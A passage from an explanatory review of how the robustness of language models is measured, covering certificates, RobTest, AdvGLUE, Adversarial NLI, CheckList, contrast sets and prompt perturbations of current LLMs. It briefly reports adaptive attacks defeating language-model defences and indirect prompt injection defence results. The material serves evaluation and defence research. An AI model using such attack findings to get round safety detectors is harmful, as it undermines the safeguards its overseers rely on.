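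The other limit is network size. Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues certified small networks. In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) applied IBP to BERT but got no usable result, because the ranges can widen exponentially with the number of layers.

#### Certificates for larger models

Randomised smoothing scales better because it doesn't track values through the network. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the model on each and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this procedure and doesn't show that the model alone is robust.

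The argument is simplest when the disturbance consists of hiding words. Suppose each word is hidden with probability m, and the model labels a share p of the masked copies correctly. An attacker then replaces d words. With probability mᵈ, all the replaced words are hidden, and the masked copy is the same as it would have been without the attack. At worst, the attacker wins all the other copies. The share of correct labels is therefore still at least

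$$p - (1 - m^d)$$

With m = 0.9 and p = 0.95, the correct label's share after five replacements is at least 0.54, so it keeps its majority whichever five words the attacker replaces and whatever the attacker puts in their place. After six replacements, the guaranteed share is 0.48, so the certificate covers at most five replacements.

Zhao and colleagues combined both methods. They used a small network with manageable interval bounds to turn the text into numbers, then added random noise to those numbers before passing them to BERT. On Yelp reviews, the system had a certified accuracy of 90.6% and an accuracy of 91.7% under a word-substitution attack. On IMDb, the figures were 76.5% and 78.3%. For each certificate, the researchers estimated the share of correct labels from a sample of about 30,000 noisy copies, so the certificate holds with at least 99.9% confidence rather than with certainty.

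Recent certificates for large language models still cover only a few changes to the input. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to detect harmful requests, smoothed it by replacing tokens (words or parts of words) at random, and could certify its decisions against an average of only 2.02 changed tokens. *CluCERT* (2025) extends smoothing to text classification by language models, also for a limited number of word substitutions. Rewriting a whole sentence changes far more than two tokens, so for paraphrases researchers still have to rely mainly on attacks and their upper bounds.

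### Worst cases, averages and curves

Robust accuracy is a worst-case score. An average-case score instead gives the model credit for each version it gets right:

$$\text{average-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|P(x_i)|}\sum_{x' \in P(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i\right]$$

If the model fails on one of an item's 100 versions, the item counts as 0 in the worst-case score and 0.99 in the average. The worst-case score is the better guide to how well a spam filter will perform against someone who can keep rewording a message until it gets through. The average is more informative when the inputs come from customers who make an occasional typo.

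Researchers who sample versions at random should also report how many they tried. Suppose a model fails on 2% of the versions of every item. Its average-case score is about 98% however many versions the researchers try. Its worst-case score is about 82% if they try ten versions of each item and about 13% if they try 100.

Chen and colleagues include both scores in RobTest, the evaluation toolkit they released in 2023. They found that most attacks could push the worst-case score close to zero when allowed heavy changes. This made models hard to compare on that score, but the average score still showed differences between them.

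The choice of score also affected which attacks looked stronger. Attacks that used the model's confidence to choose which words to change lowered the average score more, while attacks that followed fixed rules lowered the worst-case score more. Chen and colleagues suspect that the confidence-based attacks covered fewer versions because they changed only the important words.

A single score also depends on the perturbation budget, so many researchers plot accuracy against the number of changes allowed. Suppose model A scores 85% with one typo allowed and 40% with three, while model B scores 78% and 60%. Either could count as more robust depending on the budget, and a curve lets readers compare the models at the budget that fits their use.

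Curves can also expose a weak attack. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so if the measured accuracy rises, the search is missing failures. If the curve levels off, there may be no new failures to find, or the search may be missing them. In Huang and colleagues' tests with synonyms, accuracy under HotFlip flattened at larger budgets even though the full check kept finding new failures.

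### RobTest's eight dimensions

RobTest has a separate score for each of eight kinds of change, called dimensions. Its examples all start from the sentence "I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy."

| Dimension | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | Letters added, dropped, swapped, replaced or repeated | "swet" for "sweet" |
| Glyph | Characters that look similar | "ŝmârt" for "smart" |
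| Phonetic | Spellings that sound similar | "wotch" for "watch" |
| Synonym | Substitutes from a dictionary of meanings | "naughty" for "playful" |
| Contextual | Substitutes suggested by a language model | "teleplay" for "comedy" |
| Inflection | Different grammatical forms | "watched" for "watch" |
| Syntax | A different sentence structure | "In my eyes will be a witty, sweet romantic comedy." |
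| Distraction | An irrelevant addition at the end | "True is not False." |

Chen and colleagues expect malicious users to add distractions and ordinary users to produce the word-level and syntax changes. Either group might produce the three kinds of character change. The RoBERTa models that Chen and colleagues tested scored substantially differently across dimensions.

RobTest measures each dimension at several degrees of perturbation, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The definition of degree depends on the type of change. It is the share of words changed for word substitutions, the share of characters changed for malicious character changes, and one minus the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed sentences for sentence-level changes.

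#### The weighted score

Heavily altered texts are more likely to be invalid, so Chen and colleagues wanted to give them less weight. They arrange the scores θ₁ to θₙ from the highest degree of perturbation to the lowest, set V₁ = θ₁ and then update the total one score at a time:

$$V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

The last value, Vₙ, is the final score for the dimension. The parameter β controls how much of the earlier total survives each update. Suppose a model has these invented scores:

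| Degree of perturbation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score θ | 10 | 20 | 40 | 70 | 90 |
| Total V with β = 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 27.5 | 48.8 | 69.4 |

With β = 0.5, the value used in RobTest's demonstrations, the lightest change has half the total weight and the two heaviest have a sixteenth each. The final score is 69.4, compared with a plain average of 46.

The last score always has weight 1 − β, so a smaller β gives more weight to lightly altered text. The same model's final score rises to 84.6 with β = 0.2 and drops to 40.5 with β = 0.8. But the paper says that a smaller β emphasises heavily altered samples and suits high-stakes uses. That would be true if the scores ran from the lowest degree to the highest. A developer who followed this advice with the printed formula would make a safety-critical model look more robust than it does at the default setting.

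The weighting also treats all dimensions alike, although some produce valid examples far more often than others. Chen and colleagues' annotators accepted 98% of successful inflection examples at degree 0.5 but 44% of synonym examples at degree 0.05. Giving less weight to heavy changes therefore discounts good evidence about inflections and keeps a lot of bad evidence about synonyms. Chen and colleagues suggest using the annotators' validity rates as weights in future work.

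### Adversarial gain

All of these scores require a known right answer, which many summaries and chat replies don't have. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, proposed comparing how far the output moves with how far the input moved:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{D_{\text{out}}\big(f(x),\, f(x')\big)}{D_{\text{in}}(x,\, x')}$$

The researcher chooses each distance D, such as the number of changed words or one minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings. As a baseline, Henderson and colleagues also computed the gain between pairs of ordinary, unaltered items. For a model that summarised news sentences, the gain averaged 2.2 for ordinary pairs and 134.6 for attacked ones.

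Average gain is reliable only if the distances used to calculate it are accurate. In one news sentence, the attack replaced "hamas-led" with "gaza-israel" as the description of a government. The embedding distance between the two inputs was 0.00, although the meaning had clearly changed. Henderson and colleagues added 0.0001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which produced a gain of 4,694. A few values of this size can dominate an average. In one of their sentiment tests, the average gain was 13.75, with a confidence interval from −1.93 to 25.32, even though a ratio of distances cannot be negative. Gain is more useful for finding examples worth reading than for ranking models.

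### Testing a defence

When developers add a defence to a model, the easiest test is to rerun the old adversarial examples. The model will usually look more robust, because those examples were selected to fool it without the defence. An adaptive attack searches for new examples with the defence in place, taking into account how the defence works.

Suppose a developer puts a spellchecker in front of a sentiment classifier. The spellchecker corrects "terrbile" to "terrible", so a typo attack designed for the classifier alone fails. An adaptive attacker runs each candidate typo through the spellchecker and keeps the ones it corrects to the wrong word, such as "dul" to "dual" instead of "dull". The spellchecker still makes the attack harder, but measuring how much harder requires searching for attacks on the whole system.

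Retraining needs the same scrutiny. Jia and Liang's retrained model had mostly learned where the distracting sentence would be, and Huang and colleagues' model resisted HotFlip but not the typos that HotFlip had missed. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, report that most work on text defences uses some form of adversarial training. They group most of the rest into methods that detect or control perturbations and methods that provide certificates. A certified model needs adaptive testing only outside its allowed set, because the proof already covers every attack within it.

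Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks defeated 12 recent defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Adapting an attack doesn't always make it stronger. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared adaptive and non-adaptive attacks in 24 cases, and the adaptive version did at least as well in 16. Researchers should therefore run both and count an item as a failure if either succeeds.

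An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. A defence that randomly alters its input can disrupt the attack's search even when many inputs would still make the model fail. Chen, Wei and colleagues suspect this happened in their own tests of randomised defences. Measured robustness stayed above 60% even when the attack's budget was large enough to change what a request meant. They recommend also calculating a certified lower bound on robustness.

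*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing whether the attack is strong enough to evaluate the defence. An attack that fails this test will probably overestimate robustness, but one that passes may still miss some adversarial examples. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues add that unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets can bias comparisons. If an attack makes 100 queries per item against one defence and 10,000 against another, the two scores aren't comparable.

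Some defences take too many resources to test adaptively. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) included one such defence and labelled its result as non-adaptive, so that readers would not mistake resistance to a fixed set of attacks for resistance to an attacker who knows the defence.

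## How do fixed adversarial test sets and other robustness tests compare?

Researchers can compare models by attacking each one separately or by testing them all on the same fixed set of adversarial examples. A separate attack adapts to the model, so it can find weaknesses that a fixed set would miss, but it also gives each model different test items. If one model scores 40% and another 50%, the first may be less robust, or the attack may have produced more invalid texts against it. To find out, people would have to check the altered texts for both models.

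People check the texts in a fixed adversarial test set once, and each model answers each item once instead of the hundreds of times a fresh attack can take. But the set can reveal only weaknesses that a new model shares with the models researchers attacked to build it. Most of the long film reviews that TextFooler altered to fool one classifier, for example, did not fool the others. A new model can therefore do well on a fixed set and still fail under a fresh attack.

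Fixed test sets also become less reliable over time. On AddOneSent, the single-model version of Mnemonic Reader scored 56.0 in 2017. By 2023, a fine-tuned model from Gupta and colleagues scored 85.0, only 8.8 points below its score on ordinary questions. Much of that progress is probably real, but published test items can end up in training data, and a model may then have memorized the right answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis avoided this problem by testing models on newly written items.

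### Building AdvGLUE

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a fixed test set, AdvGLUE, from five tasks in GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tests. The tasks are sentiment classification, spotting duplicate questions and three versions of natural language inference.

The team drew on 14 methods: five attacks that change words, three that restructure sentences, two that add distractions and four collections of handwritten or template-based examples. TextFooler, BERT-Attack and Iyyer and colleagues' paraphrasing network are among the attacks, and Jia and Liang's distracting sentences are among the collections. For the eight attacks that change words or restructure sentences, the work had four steps:

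1. The team ran each attack against three surrogates, models that stood in for the ones the set would later test. They were a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.
2. They kept an example only if it fooled all three surrogates.
3. They discarded word-level examples in which more than 15% of the words had changed. From each sentence-level attack, they kept the examples that an automatic measure scored as closest in meaning to the originals.
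4. Five crowd workers, who had first passed a training test, labelled each remaining example. It stayed in the set only if at least four of them agreed and their label matched the original one.

Before filtering, the average attack success rate against the surrogates was between 42% and 71%, depending on the task. After filtering, it was between 2% and 7%.

Crowd workers rejected between 50% and 70% of the adversarial examples they saw, which is a poor result for the attacks. They disagreed on the label for 30–40% of these examples, and the majority chose a different label from the original for another 20–30%. Wang and colleagues say that around 90% of the examples were invalid or ambiguous, but their own breakdown doesn't support that. Between 60% and 80% of the examples dropped out before the crowd workers saw them, because they failed to fool all the surrogate models or changed too many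 words, and neither fault shows that the right answer had changed.

The figures for human accuracy are also hard to interpret. People averaged between 85% and 92% on the filtered examples, depending on the task. But Wang and colleagues calculated this by comparing one worker's label with the majority label of five workers, including that worker. They used only examples where at least four of the five had agreed, so the result could hardly have been much lower than 80%.

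The finished test set has 4,978 items. To keep them out of training data, the team published only a separate tenth of the examples, and developers have to upload their models to a server that runs the test. The upload requirement excludes any model whose owner won't share it.

### What the models of 2021 scored

Wang and colleagues tested the large versions of six pretrained models. The scores are averages over the tasks.

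| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 |

Every model scored more than 30 points lower on AdvGLUE than on GLUE. ELECTRA had the highest score on GLUE and the second lowest on AdvGLUE, so ordinary accuracy again predicted the ranking under attack poorly. Training methods designed for robustness made little difference. The most successful one, SMART, raised RoBERTa's score to 53.7 but lowered BERT's to 30.3.

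BERT did worse than random guessing on every task. This result is less remarkable than it sounds, because most of the automatic examples entered the set only if a BERT surrogate got them wrong. The BERT model in the table differs from the surrogate in its random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. The surrogate would score zero on the filtered word-level examples, while the model in the table scored between 32 and 46 on them. Some of the surrogate's failures were therefore specific to its training run rather than common to BERT models.

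ELECTRA's low score is better evidence of a shared weakness, because no ELECTRA model took part in the selection.

The results also varied by type of example. DeBERTa scored 74.9 on typos, 47.2 on added distractions and 22.8 on items from Adversarial NLI, a dataset people wrote to fool models.

### People writing against a live model

People can invent changes that an automatic attack was not programmed to make. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers write inference items while a model answered them. Each worker received a short passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a hypothesis to fit. The worker then saw the model's confidence in each label. If the model was right, the worker could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Two other people checked each hypothesis that fooled the model, and a third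 settled disagreements.

According to one passage, melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. A worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which contradicts the passage, but the model classified it as entailed. One of the three people who checked this item thought the passage neither entailed nor contradicted the sentence.

These items are adversarial only in the sense that the writer was trying to make the model fail. They have no unaltered original, so researchers cannot compare a model's score before and after a change.

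Nie and colleagues ran three rounds. After each one, they added the new items to the training data and trained a stronger model for the next. The verified error rate below is the share of all written items that fooled the model and passed the human check.

| Round | Model under attack | Verified error rate | Average time per verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 199 seconds |
| 2 | RoBERTa ensemble | 8.1% | 355 seconds |
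| 3 | Retrained RoBERTa ensemble | 8.6% | 284 seconds |

After the first round, the error rate halved and workers needed more time for each success, so the models had become harder to fool. The third round added news, fiction and other kinds of text. On its Wikipedia passages alone, the error rate was 6.9%.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this method into a web platform for inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. Once models do well on one round of examples, people write the next round to fool better models, so the benchmark should stay difficult for longer. The hate-speech project retrained its model over four rounds. The last version scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, which suggests that the model had learned more than the habits of the people who wrote examples to fool it.

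Collecting adversarial examples from human writers is expensive. An Adversarial NLI item cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. The cost tends to rise as models improve, because more of the writers' attempts to fool them fail.

A benchmark that keeps changing also makes it hard to compare a new model with an old one. Kiela and colleagues recommend testing each model on all the earlier rounds and on good fixed sets. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a companion service designed partly to make results from different times comparable. Developers can submit the models themselves, so the service can run an old model on a new round.

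### Zero by construction

Bowman objects to the way people interpret scores on sets like these. Suppose that model A gets 99% of ordinary questions right and model B gets 60%. Researchers build one test set from 1,000 of A's errors and another from 1,000 of B's. Each model scores 0% on its own set because the set contains only questions it got wrong, so these scores don't show which model is better. Any model that closely resembles A will also do badly on A's set, however capable it is.

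The test set from the first round of Adversarial NLI contains only items that a BERT model got wrong, so that model scored 0.0% on it, although it scored 91.3% on SNLI.

Human annotators often disagree about inference items because the answer is a matter of judgement, so even a careful annotator will sometimes differ from the majority. That annotator, too, would score 0% on a test set made only of the items where they differed. The checker who disagreed about the melee weapons would have lost a point for that disagreement.

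Bowman concludes that absolute scores on adversarial test sets are meaningless as measures of what a model can do. He found papers that cited Adversarial NLI to claim, for example, that language models ignore negation, without mentioning that the people who wrote its examples had been looking for failures.

His objection applies to accuracy on the selected items but not to the verified error rate. That rate also counts the attempts the model answered correctly, so it would distinguish model A from model B. The comparison is fair only if the writers are equally skilled and the passages equally difficult, as Nie and colleagues acknowledge.

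Dynabench's published error rates are harder to use. Kiela and colleagues report a verified error rate of 33.2% for inference, more than three times the 9.5% that Nie and colleagues report for Adversarial NLI as a whole. Yet Adversarial NLI supplied more than 99% of the inference examples in Dynabench's count, so the two rates cannot both describe the same examples.

### Comparing models on an adversarial set

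Even if absolute scores are not very informative, the differences between models might be. Bowman treats this as a separate question. For example, comparing RoBERTa with XLNet (another pretrained model of the time) on a set written against BERT seems reasonable, because neither was directly used to select the items.

It becomes less reasonable when one of the models resembles the one under attack. Nie and colleagues trained three models on the same data, including all three rounds of Adversarial NLI:

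| Model | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa | Round 3, written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

On Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa led BERT by 16.4 points in round 1, where the examples were written to fool BERT. In rounds 2 and 3, where they were written to fool RoBERTa instead, RoBERTa's lead over BERT shrank to less than a point and it fell behind XLNet. RoBERTa was ahead of both models on SNLI and MultiNLI.

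The later rounds were harder for all three models, which may have narrowed the gaps between their scores. Each test set also has only 1,000 to 1,200 items, so the 1.8-point gap between XLNet and RoBERTa in round 2 could be due to chance. But greater difficulty alone would not easily explain why the model that was best on ordinary tests lost its lead.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) supports the same conclusion with an experiment on Adversarial NLI and a similar question-answering dataset. Stronger adversary models produced items that lowered scores in general, but the adversary model's own score fell disproportionately. A developer choosing between RoBERTa and XLNet should therefore prefer a test set collected against neither model.

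Collecting errors from several different models reduces the bias that comes from relying on one. Dynabench's fourth inference round used two models with different designs, and Kiela and colleagues suggest larger ensembles if a set depends too heavily on one model. They also acknowledge that a set can't include models that don't exist yet. An ensemble of current models is only a rough substitute for future ones, and it works only if the current models are already fairly good at the task.

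Researchers can also make a harder test by filtering the easy items out of an existing one. Phang and colleagues did this with 18 adversary models in turn and found that stronger adversaries left harder items. The filtering method they adapted originally used groups of weak models. This avoids the most direct way to produce a score of zero, which is to remove every item the tested model gets right, but Bowman warns that the method can still distort absolute scores by any amount.

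### Data from another source

Three other kinds of test avoid this problem because researchers don't have to choose items by whether a particular model fails on them. Each kind detects a different weakness.

| Test | Source of the items | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-domain test | Another dataset for the same task | The model depends on features of its training data. |
| CheckList | Templates and edits aimed at one skill | The model lacks that skill even in simple sentences. |
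| Contrast set | Experts' small edits to ordinary test items | The model overlooks details that change the answer. |

An out-of-domain test uses data from a source the model was not trained on, such as product reviews for a model trained on film reviews. Gupta and colleagues searched 177 publications for pairs of training and test sets used this way. They then fine-tuned their 19 models on the training sets.

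In the first version of their analysis, Gupta and colleagues counted a pair as no longer hard if at least one of the five best models lost no more than 3% on the new source. Fifteen of the 62 pairs (24%) met this standard. By the same standard, 40% of pairs were no longer hard for Mistral-7B, which was given a few examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned.

Mistral-7B's result shows a flaw in the standard. A model that scores 60% on both sources shows no drop but is unreliable on both, and Mistral-7B was often mediocre on the familiar data too. The revised analysis therefore also requires more than 90% accuracy on the familiar source, and Gupta and colleagues now list 14 pairs as largely solved.

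Many other pairs of training and test datasets were still difficult. Models trained on MultiNLI did well on SNLI but poorly on an inference dataset built from dialogues. No reading-comprehension model reached an F1 score of 90 on one source and a similar score on others.

A model may score lower on new data because the style is unfamiliar, the questions are harder, or the annotators followed different rules. Testing people on both the old and new data would show whether the new questions are harder, but would not separate the other causes.

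### Behavioural tests with CheckList

Software engineers test a program by giving it inputs for which they know what should happen. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied this idea to language models with a method called CheckList. The user lists the skills that a task needs, such as handling negation or the order of events, and tests each one in up to three ways:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple items with known answers. A template can produce thousands of them, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service".
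- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the answer alone, such as a typo or a different city name.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline, for example, should not make the model rate the tweet as more positive.

The last two compare a model's answers before and after a change, so they also work on unlabelled texts. An invariance test resembles an adversarial attack without the search, so it usually finds fewer failures. But its failure rate better estimates how often a random change of that kind makes the model fail.

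Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment-analysis services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed 5.6%, 10.2% and 10.4% of their answers. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the services were wrong 100%, 90.4% and 100% of the time. A test based only on typos would have missed the second, much larger weakness.

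A high failure rate can also come from a mismatch between the test and the model. In the same experiment, the BERT model failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", and the RoBERTa model failed on 81.8%. Their training data had only two labels, positive and negative. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral if the model's confidence in "positive" was between one-third and two-thirds, but neither model had learned to express neutrality this way.

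The RoBERTa model for detecting duplicate questions was 91.3% accurate on the ordinary test set, but it failed every item in two CheckList tests, making seemingly opposite errors. In one test, it treated "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?" as different questions. In the other, it treated "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" as the same question.

Gupta and colleagues ran 53 CheckList tests for this task on their 19 fine-tuned models. All 19 scored at least 89% on the ordinary test set, but one averaged only 51% on CheckList. The table shows the best model from each of five families.

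| Model | Parameters | Tests with at least 95% accuracy | Tests with under 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 45.3% | 28.3% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 435 million | 45.3% | 22.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 26.4% | 35.8% |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.7 billion | 34.0% | 32.1% |
| T5-11B | 11.3 billion | 45.3% | 15.1% |

None of the models reached 95% accuracy on more than 24 of the 53 tests. T5-11B did no better than RoBERTa-Large by that standard despite being about 30 times its size, although it had fewer very low scores. Larger models in a family usually did better overall, but accuracy on some tests fell by 10% or more from one size to the next larger one.

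### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes contrast sets as almost the opposite of adversarial examples. An expert makes a small edit that usually changes the right answer, and the model should change its answer too. Contrast sets are good at exposing overstable models, which keep the same answer when they should change it.

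In one original item, Colonel Collins "followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", and the model has to work out which event came first. The edited version replaces "once" with "before", which reverses the order. The editors worked without seeing any model's answers, to avoid tailoring the set to one model's quirks. For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, or about 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items.

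A contrast set consists of an original item and its edited versions. The main score, contrast consistency, is the share of the M sets on which the model gets every item right:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ \min_{(x',y') \in C_j} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y'\right]$$

Cⱼ is the j-th set, including its original item. Like robust accuracy, consistency gives no credit for a set if the model fails on any version, but here each version x′ has its own correct answer y′. Gardner and colleagues tested leading models of the time on ten datasets, including these four:

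| Dataset and task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, sentiment | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP, reasoning with numbers | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| MATRES, order of events | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |

The edited items were not much harder for people. When team members tested themselves on items they had not written, their accuracy on IMDb fell from 94.3% on the original items to 93.9% on the edited ones. The largest of the four measured drops was 6.8 points, on a reading-comprehension dataset.

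Consistency is hard to compare across datasets because it depends on how many items each set has. Each IMDb set has one original and one edited review. If errors on the two were independent, consistency would be 0.938 × 0.842, or 79%, which is close to the actual 77.8%. The BoolQ sets have nearly six items each on average. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each item right would get every item right in only about 53% of sets of six. Low consistency on large sets can therefore come from a moderate error rate.

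The same arithmetic applies to Gupta and colleagues' results for Flan-T5-11B, whose developers had already trained it on the training data for nearly all the datasets. Its consistency was lower than its score on the original items for every dataset, as one would expect of any model that makes errors. The comparison with 2020 is more informative because the test sets had not changed. Consistency had risen a good deal on four datasets, including IMDb, but on BoolQ and DROP it had not risen as much as the score on the original items. Asking the model to write out its reasoning before answering did not improve consistency on any dataset.

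Gardner and colleagues point out that passing a contrast set is weaker evidence than failing one, because the editors can try only a few of the possible changes. Failures can still be informative in much newer models. Ismailov and Asanova made the same kind of edit to programming problems in 2025, and many of the models' programs still solved the original task.

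## How well do current language models hold up when their tasks are altered?

Developers trained most of the models in the older experiments for one task, so an attacker could alter only the test item. A current large language model gets its task from a prompt, which may contain an instruction, worked examples, a question, answer options, and text from a search engine or another program. An attacker could alter any of these parts.

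| Part of the prompt | A change that should make no difference |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Choose the correct option" becomes "Pick the right answer". |
| Worked examples | The same examples appear in another order. |
| Answer options | "Prague" moves from option A to option C. |
| Question | "What city did Tesla move to?" becomes "Waht city did Tesla move to?" |
| Supplied text | The passage about Tesla gains a sentence about someone else. |

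Earlier benchmarks tended to cover only some of the ways a task can be altered. PromptBench (2024) concentrated on changes to instructions, while other studies varied the order of the answer options. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) combines four groups of changes: damaged words, padding such as quotation marks around the prompt, added material such as a persona, and paraphrases. It applies them to tasks with a checkable answer, so a program can score the responses.

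### Why one clean score is not enough

A prompted model's accuracy on unaltered problems depends on how it is tested. On the original problems from GSM8K, a school maths dataset, Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.8% in Romanou and colleagues' tests, but 92% and 95% on two samples of 100 problems in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The difference must come mostly from the prompts, settings and scoring, because sampling error on 100 problems is far smaller than 40 points.

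Even adding blank space to a prompt can change a model's score. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 78.6% on Romanou and colleagues' multiple-choice questions. Adding five spaces to each end of the prompt raised its score to 80.1%, and adding five quotation marks lowered it to 76.8%. An attack that lowered this model's score by one point would have had a smaller effect than either of these ordinary formatting changes.

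Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, show how a single prompt can mislead. They gave models short Python programs from the CRUXEval benchmark and asked what each would output. GPT-5.2 was right on 99.1% of 684 programs with their original inputs. With ten new inputs for each program, its average accuracy was 79.6%, an apparent loss of almost 20 points.

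They then used another prompt, which told the model to track data types and to consider that a program might end in an error. Accuracy was now 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the new ones, so the loss had disappeared. Let Aⱼ be a model's clean accuracy under prompt j and A′ⱼ its accuracy on altered items under the same prompt. Averaged over J prompts, the drop is

$$\text{drop} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(A_j - A'_j\right)$$

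GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped by 19.5 points with the original prompt and 0.2 with the new one, an average of 9.9, while its clean accuracy differed by 23 points between the two prompts. The new prompt was more than a rewording, since it led the model to predict errors in about 4% of the cases it had originally got right. Still, anyone who had started with the new prompt would have found almost no weakness to new inputs.

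Researchers should choose several ordinary phrasings of each task before the attack and measure clean accuracy under each. They should also repeat some prompts exactly, because many models give different answers to the same text. A drop in accuracy should be called adversarial only if it is larger than the differences caused by ordinary phrasings and repeated runs.

Romanou and colleagues estimate how much wording matters by splitting the variance of a model's results. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the version of the prompt:

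$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

The brittleness score is the share of the variance in a model's results that comes from getting the same question right in one version and wrong in another. The rest of the variance comes from differences between questions, so a model that gets some questions right in every version and the others wrong in every version scores zero. The score was roughly half for most of the open-weight models (those that anyone can download) and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

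Each prompt ran only once, so the brittleness score also includes any random variation between runs. It is also a poor measure of how often a model fails. A model that got each question wrong in exactly one of its 100 versions would have a brittleness score of 100% and an accuracy of 99%.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly in science, mathematics, logic and general academic knowledge. The table gives average accuracy for five of the models. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which changed each question's sentence structure.

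| Model | Unaltered | Typos | Quotation marks | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 64.7 | 73.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen-32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 76.9 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 59.8 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 34.2 | 21.9 | 45.3 |

Typos lowered every model's score, but the test was severe, since each word had a 50% chance of being selected for a typo. Paraphrases made little difference except to GPT-5, which lost 5.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 12.4). The wide interval means that the effect varied greatly between benchmarks.

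Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check whether 2,400 questions with typos, missing small words, or merged or split words still contained the information needed to answer them. GPT-5 flagged only five. Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of the items, but with each other on only 89%. Given that much disagreement, at least one expert probably judged more than a few items invalid. The invalid share may therefore be several percent, which would matter for a drop of four points.

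Some of the losses came from how the answers were formatted. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level changes reduced Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model's logic was often intact, but its code would not run because it had copied stray spaces from the prompt, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)".

Answer format may also have lowered the multiple-choice scores. In a separate analysis, Romanou and colleagues excluded questions for which their program could not extract an answer. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 92.0% on unaltered questions and lost 2.8 points when questions had typos, extra spaces or missing small words, compared with an average loss of 5.1 points for the same three changes in the main results. The separate analysis also weighted the benchmarks differently, so the extraction failures may not explain the whole difference.

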